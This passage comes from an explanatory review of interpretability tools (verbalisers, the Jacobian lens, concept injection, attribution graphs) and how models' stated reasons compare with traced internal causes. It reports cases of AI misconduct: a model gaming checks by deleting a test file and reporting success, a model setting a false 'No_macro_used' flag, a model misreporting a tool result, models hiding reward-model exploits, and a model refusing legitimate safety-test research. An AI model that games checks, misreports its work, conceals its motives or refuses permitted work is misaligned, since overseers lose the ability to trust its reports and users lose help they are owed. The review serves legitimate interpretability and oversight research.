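The results support using the method to compare one test with another but, as the researchers say, not reading its percentages as probabilities. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a small error rate adds up. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged. With a 1% chance, about 39% would be. The method can also underreport awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model had openly written down, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of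 tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

### True themes and false details

Verbalisers often make checkable claims about the text, and many of these are wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that did not appear in the passage. About 64% of its claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about other details. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

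Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because true claims recurred more often than false ones. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims. All these checks concern claims about what the text says. An engineer already has the text and wants to know how the model interpreted it, and there are no known correct answers for checking claims about that. The same rules of thumb may work for those claims, but nobody has shown this.

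### Starting a verbaliser on falsehoods

Another worry is that, because of the warm start, the descriptions might reflect Claude's guesses more than the model's activations. In August 2026, researchers tested this with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B by changing what Claude wrote.

They first had Claude add "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within the first 12% of training. The loss should have this effect, since a sentence that appears in every description takes up limited space without helping the reconstructor. Praise of Carthage mixed into the guesses took a little longer to disappear, but after 200 of the 780 training steps, fewer than 1% of descriptions mentioned the city.

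In the next experiment, they told Claude to make only false statements about each text, which it mostly managed.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start ended up reconstructing almost as well as the normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were "implausible", the researchers' term for claims that did not fit the text. This resembles the second verbaliser in the dogs and baking example. The normal version also gives little reassurance, because reinforcement learning made its claims less accurate.

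The researchers suggest two explanations. Even when Claude was supposed to confabulate, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to decode.

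It is unclear how much of this applies to larger models. The normal Qwen verbaliser was far less accurate than Anthropic's, even though its FVE was higher (0.70 against 0.61 for Opus 4.6). A verbaliser for a stronger model, trained on more text, may do better for reasons that can't be found by studying a 7-billion-parameter model. But the comparison shows that a high FVE is not evidence that the descriptions are true.

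### Rewarding claims that match the text

One proposed repair is to reward the verbaliser for true claims as well as for good reconstruction. A researcher working with Qwen 3.6-27B found that about 90% of the specific claims in the descriptions, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the text. Yet swapping these specifics for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general themes lowered it by 0.072. A wrong name can still help a reconstructor, since calling a man James instead of Mike conveys that the text mentions a man.

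The researcher added a score for the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the text. If the description mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" is in the text, the score is 0.5. After 800 more training steps, this score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language models acting as judges preferred the new descriptions to the old ones 84% of the time.

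So a verbaliser can become more accurate about the text without losing its ability to reconstruct. It is harder to say whether it also becomes more accurate about the model. The new score covers only names and numbers that a reader could find in the text, so a verbaliser could score well by recovering more of the input. The score does not directly reward correct reports of a suspicion, a plan or an intermediate step that the text never mentions. For those, the best available test is still to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

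### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers a specific question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers can therefore ask about the property that interests them, rather than hope that a general description will mention it. They train oracles on activations for which they already know some answers. For instance, if a user has told a model to discuss a paradox in quantum mechanics, researchers can take an activation from later in the conversation and train the oracle to say what the model is doing.

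But an oracle can also base its answer on the question alone, for example when an engineer asks whether the model thought the user was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that slightly rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently produced an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. They consider such errors harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because the oracle can make up an answer that fits the question. They trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

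### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens can't invent a story in this way, because it produces only a ranked list of words and calculates the list directly. It gave the reading "spider" in the question about web-spinning animals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens in July 2026, defines it in two steps:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

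lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the first line, h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is the Jacobian from the earlier activation to the final one, the same kind of grid that Olah suggested matching when training transcoders. Averaging these grids over positions and a thousand texts gives one fixed matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. The second line uses this matrix to map the activation to the last layer, then applies the model's usual last steps: rescaling (norm), the unembedding W_U, and the function that turns logits into probabilities (softmax).

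An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly, without J_ℓ. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the unembedding takes the score for "the" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second, and the later layers swap the two numbers. For a mid-layer activation of (2, 0), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (0, 2), so it correctly gives "spider" the higher score. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial that tries both methods on a small 34-layer Gemma model, shows a similar difference. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" by layer 21 and ranked it first in the next three layers.

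The averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from the activation's effect in one particular sentence. It also makes the lens an approximation, because the later layers process different texts differently.

### A small set of reportable states

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers found that only about 25 of these directions are usually active at once in the middle layers. They use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can express. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

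To test whether the J-space affects what the model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby", the model said "rugby". This result is unsurprising on its own because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so the researchers also derived a representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded activations on prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average over other concepts. They then split each representation into its J-space component, which made up only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space component put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

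The same component also carried reasoning that the model did not write down. In 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, the researchers represented that step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. Swapping the J-space component of this average changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest of the average. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers. As the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. When told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting, the model copied the sentence correctly while the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

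### When the report and the behaviour come apart

Some of what a model does doesn't depend on these reportable states. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's internal "Spanish" direction for "French". The model said the passage was in French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

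The researchers found something similar with line lengths. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how long each line is, and Sonnet 4.5 did this without any numbers appearing in the lens. When they asked for the length directly, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing the lens directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not move the line break in the continuation task.

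The model's answer about the length and its choice of where to break the line depended on different internal states, so one could be changed without the other. An engineer who asks a model why it did something can therefore get an answer that is sincere, in the sense that it follows from an internal state, but wrong about what drove the behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have been in a similar position.

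The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers. They spared the words the model was about to write, to avoid simply blocking its output. Sonnet 4.5 still classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and picked answers out of a passage about as well as before. But heavy suppression reduced its accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unspoken middle step. The model also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

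Performance on school mathematics problems fell considerably less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers interpret this to mean that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its J-space. This gives some mechanistic support to the idea that the model uses its chain of thought to solve such problems, though it does not show that every step is faithful.

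### What critics and replications found

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, accepts the main finding that models store intermediate results in a readable form. The reviewer's group reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 short prompts to fit the lens. The reviewer considers it unlikely that the results arise because "France" and "Paris" have similar directions, so that swapping one amounts to swapping the other, since swapping the unspoken step takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

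The review is more cautious about using the lens in practice. It says the lens will probably miss some concepts and produce false positives, and it recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. It also questions one result about evaluation awareness. When Anthropic's researchers removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional" during the blackmail test, the model sometimes behaved worse, as if it no longer suspected a test. According to the review's later discussion, the removal may only have kept the model from writing that the scenario was a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. A reader who commented on the review had used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to try to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only counted words, but the difference was too small to pass the test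 the reader had set in advance.

The lens has a direction only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text that the model reads) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the model relates them. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the model gave the new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept had barely registered in the lens, so a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

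The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that 25 active directions do not mean 25 separate thoughts, because many of the words are near-synonyms or aspects of a single scene. Later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas. Readers of the lens should therefore not count five related words as five independent pieces of evidence.

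One attempt at replication failed. *J-Lens*, a report on GPT-2, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and also on a task that should have favoured it. The author fitted the lens on 30 texts, which was probably enough, since increasing the number to 150 made little difference and Anthropic found in its own tests that ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the models where the lens has worked, and Anthropic's researchers say they don't know whether small models organise their activations the same way.

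Even in large models, readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *R-lens* addresses this by changing how gradients pass backwards through the network, which reduces the build-up of errors. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) added a further improvement, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in its sample texts equal weight, although some contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. In their tests, it revealed unspoken intermediate steps more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

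### Can a model report a state that someone has planted?

The most direct way to get an internal state into words would be to ask the model. To find out whether its answer is right, a researcher needs to know what the state is, and one way to know is to put it there. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried this in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure, known as concept injection. For each of 50 random words, the researcher records the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracts the average over other words:

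v = h_word − h̄

While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds this vector to its activations, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in these experiments, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. It almost never reported an injected thought in control trials.

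A rate of 20% is far too low for an engineer to rely on, but it is hard to explain as guessing, because the model could have named so many other words. The vector for "bread" might simply make the model more likely to write "bread". That would explain why the model names the concept, but not why it first says that something unusual is present. The vector might also make the model more likely to answer "yes". Researchers can check this by injecting the same vector and asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

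Another remedy is to stop the injection before the model answers, so that the vector can affect the answer only through what the model stored while reading. *Latent Introspection* (2026) does this, mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and finds that models can detect concepts injected earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with the Jacobian lens, injecting a single lens direction, such as "lightning", only while Sonnet 4.5 read the user's question. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the right one in most trials. "Lightning" appeared in the response only where the model had to say what it had detected. When the researchers injected the part of a concept that lay outside the J-space, the model rarely reported the concept, even at several times the strength.

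Results in other replications depend heavily on experimental details. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extended the test to 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B and used the layer and strength that gave the highest success rate, so its rates show the model's best performance. Its vectors also differ in length. At the same α, a vector one standard deviation above the average length gives a push about 50% larger than one a standard deviation below, and some concepts may be easier to detect for that reason alone. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which takes a more qualified view of these abilities, rescales every vector to the same length first.

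*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) grades Llama and Qwen models separately on detecting an injected concept and on identifying it. A model that reports an injection may name the right concept, name a wrong one, or stay vague. The paper concludes that detecting an injection does not depend on identifying the concept. It excludes garbled and off-topic answers from its detection rates, which is reasonable but raises the rates. If 40 of 100 answers are garbled and 15 of the other 60 report an injection, the detection rate is 25%, although only 15% of all trials produced a detection.

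If models can tell that something has changed but not what, their reports would be of limited use in tracing an output. An engineer would learn that an internal state was unusual but would still need a lens or a patch to identify it. The model might also guess the missing content, as the shoppers did when they praised the stockings.

A wrong report can still reflect a real state. In one trial, Anthropic's researchers injected no thought but began Sonnet 4.5's answer for it with a claim to have detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", and the lens had already shown "elephant" among its top words at the comma after "If so", while the model was still reading the question.

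## What do traces show when set beside the reasons a model gives?

Researchers know what a true report would contain when they inject a thought into a model, but not when the model gives an ordinary answer. For an ordinary answer, they have to trace how the model produced it and compare the trace with the reason the model gives. If the two disagree, they need an intervention that would give a different result depending on which is right. Most of the detailed comparisons so far come from Anthropic and concern its own Claude models.

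### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The attribution graph, which maps how features acted on one another, showed that the model had used a different method.

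Two paths ran in parallel. On one, features for the rough size of the numbers activated a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activated another for "the sum is near 92". On the other, which dealt only with last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated an entry in what acts like a memorised addition table, and this activated "the sum ends in 5". Either path alone leaves many possible answers, since 91 and 94 are also near 92, and 15 and 25 also end in 5, but together they leave 95.

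None of these features represents a carried 1. The method doesn't need one, because the rough estimate covers the whole sum and already includes the extra ten. The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation where Haiku gave its explanation and found the same features as in the bare sum.

The researchers intervened on the same table entry in a different task, completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The entry activates there because Haiku has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the entry sets the last digit. It isn't evidence against Haiku's claim that it carried the 1, because 9 and 9 make 18, so the school method would also give 98. Swapping in a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 and 2, would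 be a better test for 36 + 59. The school method would then give 83, and the two paths would give 93, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 3. On this evidence, the case against Haiku's explanation depends mainly on the graph.

Studies of other models partly support this picture. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same mechanism to add months, weekdays and times of day. The mechanism represents numbers as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit but can't distinguish 15 from 95, so the model also needs the others. This resembles the way Haiku splits addition between pathways.

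But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for each digit position and confirmed them by intervention, which sounds closer to column addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct does something more complex than pattern matching when it adds, though it doesn't necessarily use a human algorithm. The same explanation about carrying could therefore be false for one model and nearly true for another.

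### Three pieces of written reasoning

Haiku explained the sum after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at steps that Haiku wrote before answering three mathematics problems.

One problem required the square root of 0.64, and Haiku wrote 0.8. The graph showed that Haiku got the 8 by computing the square root of 64, so the written step was faithful.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which we know is false even without the graph, because it had no access to one. The graph contained nothing that looked like a calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding a mechanism, because attribution graphs miss a good deal. The researchers suggest, for example, that Haiku might have favoured certain digits because cosines are often close to 1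 or −1.

In the remaining problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The graph ran from the user's 4 and the multiplier 5, through features for dividing by 5, to the 0.8. Haiku had therefore worked backwards from the user's answer to get the cosine, though its written steps started with the cosine. A rough check of the cosine might not have exposed this, because the true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.

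To test this trace, the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and Haiku moved away from 0.8. They also changed the answer that the user suggested, and Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When they changed the suggestion in the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but still gave 8 as the root of 64.

Changing the suggestion is enough to show that the answer followed the user, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The suppression result shows how the answer followed the user, and rules out the possibility that Haiku wrote any plausible cosine and then ignored it at the last step. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all, because it treats the model's attention as fixed.

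### Reasons written for a decision already made

Other groups have found similar backwards reasoning in models that anyone can download. They mostly used probes and steering (adding a direction to the activations to push the model towards an answer). These methods can locate a decision but usually can't map the steps that led to it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that follow a hint and then justify the answer on other grounds. Probes could predict this before the model wrote any reasoning, and could detect it afterwards even when it wasn't apparent from the text.

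Two papers went further by changing the model's decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer before the reasoning began, and that steering along the probe's direction changed the answer. Models steered to a wrong answer then wrote reasoning to support it. Sometimes they invented facts, sometimes the conclusion didn't follow from the facts, and quite often both happened. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, similarly steered models' decisions about whether to call a tool. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversal.

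These results show that models will justify a decision with reasons that didn't produce it, but not how often this happens when nobody is steering the model. An answer that a probe can read early may also be only a first guess that later reasoning could overturn.

How much the written reasoning matters seems to depend on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B while the models reasoned. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could read the final answer long before a monitor could infer it from the text. Stopping the models once the probe indicated they had settled on an answer saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it saved at most 30%, and the models seemed to be actually reasoning. When the models wrote that they were changing their minds, the probes usually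 showed a large shift too.

In one case the decision seems to have formed very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model at four points in its reasoning before it decided whether to act. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, then 0.976 at the end. Guessing would score 0.5, and a method that used only the text scored 0.631. The decision may have existed earlier in a form that the probe couldn't read, but these scores suggest that the model hadn't decided at the start. The paper also warns that a probe applied after the reasoning may pick up what the model has just written. Agreement between such a probe and the stated reason is therefore poor evidence that the reason came first.

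### A tool returns 492

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a case in which the model misreported a tool's result. A user gave it a simple calculation and asked it to use a code-running tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported the result as 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

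The attribution graph suggested a more ordinary cause than a deliberate cover-up, a possibility the researchers investigated partly because they had noticed active features for bugs and deception. Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, an "ends in 91" feature from the question competed with an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The model attended more strongly to its earlier answer and reported 491.

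Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same case using a verbaliser. Its descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 had calculated 491 in advance and gone back to it. Deception appeared in the descriptions at the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it. If the model had planned to deceive the user, we would expect some sign of this in the earlier descriptions.

Opus 4.6 did seem to detect the problem after it wrote 491. Features for deception and false information became active, and when the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The activity in the features that had raised suspicion was real, but it seems to have been a reaction to the false report rather than its cause.

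The verbaliser and the graph work differently, so their agreement is decent evidence about where 491 came from. Neither document reports suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reports 492, which would be the most direct test. They also don't explain why the model attended more to its own answer. A learned habit of smoothing over surprising results could work through attention without first activating a deception feature. That seems less likely than simple competition between two numbers, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

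### Reasons that never reach the page

In other cases the model gives no reason, but a reading of its activations suggests one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a training task that the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True", which served no purpose in the program. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but a verbaliser described the activations at that line as a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

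Part of the difficulty is that the description is plausible. Anyone who saw a variable with that name in a script full of macros would suspect an attempt to fool a checker. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could have drawn the same conclusion from whatever its input revealed about the text. Anthropic's researchers state that they didn't test whether the reasoning about a grader affected the output. In *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for a wider audience, Anthropic wrote more firmly that the method had "revealed" the model thinking about how to avoid detection.

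The same system card describes a case where the model did state a reason. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, on the grounds that deletion didn't count as modification and that the test was old and unnecessary. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. At about a tenth of the tokens, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to grading, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Features from a sparse autoencoder indicated that the model was knowingly breaking a rule, but none of them represented a grader. The researchers trust the verbaliser here and suspect that the autoencoder was too small to learn one. They may be right, but the autoencoder hasn't confirmed the claim about grading.

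An experiment on Opus 4.6 provides better evidence, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened by adding a line of code to the system prompt that gave a reward for even numbers. When they then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, Opus 4.6 answered 42. It almost always gave an even number with the line and always gave an odd one without it, which is enough to show that the line caused the even answers. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser described the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward, suspecting a test, and not yet having settled on an odd or even answer.

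To test whether the model's representation of the reward affected its choice, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, at the end of the reward line, so that the text described even numbers as penalised. As in the rhyme experiment, they turned the edit into a change to the activation, averaged over five descriptions. Adding this change at that one position made odd answers much more common, with a larger effect than adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

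The random vector rules out that any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well, but the idea of a penalty could still make the model more obedient in general. Researchers could check this by rewarding odd numbers instead and making the same edit. If the edit changes the reward the model predicts, even answers should become more common, whereas a more obedient model would keep giving odd ones.

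The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt and even on tiny numerical differences between runs, and the researchers report that it doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. So although the intervention is good evidence about what happened in their set-up, it is weak evidence about how Opus 4.6 usually responds to rewards.

### When the stated reason is right

Some of the reasons a model gives are consistent with its traces. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

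The word "preeclampsia" wasn't in the question, but the graph showed features for it before Haiku answered. Pregnancy contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented as possible diagnoses. Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, as it did with the sum, but this one correctly named a state the answer depended on.

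A similar question about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles gave a less clear result. Haiku proposed asking about chest pain and listed several heart conditions that chest pain could indicate. Features for some of these conditions contributed to the answer, but the symptoms in the question activated one important group of features only weakly. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku had weighed the diagnoses against each other.

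The Opus 4.6 system card describes a case in which the trace agreed with the model's stated reasons for a refusal. A user asked for help disguising safety tests so that other models wouldn't recognise them. This is legitimate research, but Opus 4.6 refused, saying that the request was deceptive and that the project would undermine safety tests. The second reason made little sense, since the project was meant to improve the tests, and the researchers worried that it might be a cover story. They found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the prompt, and they found no new signs of concealment when it gave its reasons.

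This supports the view that the model refused because it misread the request as harmful. However, the researchers didn't suppress the features to see whether the model would then help. The absence of concealment features is also weak evidence, because the autoencoder may not have learned such features. Anthropic made the same point about the missing grader feature in Mythos Preview.

### Missing access or dishonesty?

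A model that gives a false reason isn't necessarily lying. To lie about a cause, it would have to represent that cause in a form it could report, then report something else. A model without access to the cause can only guess, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

Haiku seems to have said that it carried the 1 because it lacks access to how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues point out that training adjusted Haiku's weights until its sums came out right, but Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Nothing in this process ensures that its explanations describe how it adds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this lack of access more plausible, because it found that models can report only a small part of what they represent. That part included the intermediate results of silent calculations, so perhaps a model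 can often report the numbers it reached but not the procedure that produced them.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Haiku that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score responses during training. Other researchers had trained it to conceal this by penalising it for mentioning the biases. Features for these biases were active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One was a supposed bias towards poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Here the model represented a cause of its output that training had discouraged it from disclosing.

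The 491 case doesn't show this pattern, because the signs of deception appeared only with the false report. The even numbers are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 seems to have represented the reward, but the user had asked only for a number, and leaving out a reason isn't the same as giving a false one. The "No_macro_used" flag is a false statement regardless of what produced it, but calling it an attempt to deceive depends on an untested description.

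*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separates two errors in a model's account of what influenced its answer. These are omissions, where the model leaves out something that had an influence, and false attributions, where it credits something that didn't. Under the paper's scoring, a model that always claims an influence, or never claims one, gets only 0.5. With simple accuracy, if nine in ten pieces of information had no effect, a model that always denied any influence would score 90% while missing every real one.

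The paper reports that training on counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different) makes models better at this task, so at least some of these errors aren't permanent. But the improvement doesn't show that models gain access to their own computations, because they could instead be learning a more accurate theory of what usually influences them.

Some mismatches are plainly not concealment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe problems where Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 even though its written calculation kept giving 24. The model wrote about this with apparent frustration, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to hide the mismatch.

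### How far the cases generalise

These cases can't show how often stated reasons are wrong. Researchers chose them because they were interesting and because the tools gave a readable result, which attribution graphs often don't. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find in the three mathematics problems, and they call the set-up somewhat artificial. An engineer investigating an unexplained failure doesn't know what to expect in this way. Estimating a rate takes many examples chosen in advance, as in Young's hint tests, but such tests reveal much less about the mechanism.

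The evidence also comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, which trained the models, built the tools and selected the examples. Outsiders can't repeat the traces because Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models. The studies of open models independently support the general finding that written reasons can follow a decision instead of producing it, but they don't confirm any of the individual traces below.

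| Case | Stated reason | Traced cause | Intervention | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | Carried the 1 | Rough size and last digit, on separate paths | Swapping a table entry changed the last digit in a related task | Fairly firm on the two paths; the swap didn't test the carry |
| Square root of 0.64 | Calculated it | Square root of 64 | Changing the user's suggestion left the 8 unchanged | Firm; the accounts agree |
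| Cosine, no suggestion | Used a calculator | No visible calculation | None | The claim is false; a guess is likely |
| Cosine, user suggests 4 | Calculated it | Divided 4 by 5 | Suppressing the steps and changing the suggestion both changed the result | Firm, but not on why it used the suggestion |
| Tool returns 492 | The tool returned 491 | An answer worked out before the tool call | None reported | Fairly firm on the source, less so on the motive |
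| "No_macro_used" flag | None | Possibly an attempt to fool a grader | None | Weak |
| Even number | None | Reward for even numbers | Removing the reward line, or editing "reward" to "penalty", gave more odd answers | Firm in the original set-up, which is hard to replicate |
| Preeclampsia | Symptoms suggest preeclampsia | Preeclampsia features | Suppressing them changed the answer | Firm; the accounts agree |
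| Refusal to disguise tests | The request is deceptive and harmful | Features for deceptive and harmful requests | None | Moderate; the accounts agree |

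## Do traces help engineers find and fix faults?

To repair a model, an engineer has to find the cause of the fault, choose a change, and confirm that the change worked. A trace may help with one step and be little use for another. In the loan model, the trace identifies the postcode as the cause of a strange score, but it doesn't show whether the lender should delete the postcode column, retrain the model on better data or alter an internal state. The lender also has to test the repaired model on cases that distinguish the half repair from the full repair, because the two give identical scores on every old record.

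### From Russian replies to untranslated training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or another language to people who had written only in English. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which could have prompted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser, which describes activations in words, over the transcript. Its descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

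They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Verbalisers often invent details, but random mentions of languages would not have matched the replies so consistently.

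The model seemed to treat the user's language as certain before the prompt gave any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected a mistake in the training data, perhaps prompts that had been translated from Russian into English while their responses were left in Russian. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from subtle cues in the English and to answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

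The investigation of internal states therefore led to a fact about the training data. In principle, someone could have found it by reading the data, but the training set is enormous and nobody knew what to look for. The verbaliser narrowed the search. It did not supply a full trace, since the researchers don't report changing the "Russian" state to see whether the reply changed. The most direct test of their conclusion would be to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and count the foreign-language replies, a count that requires no access to the model's internals.

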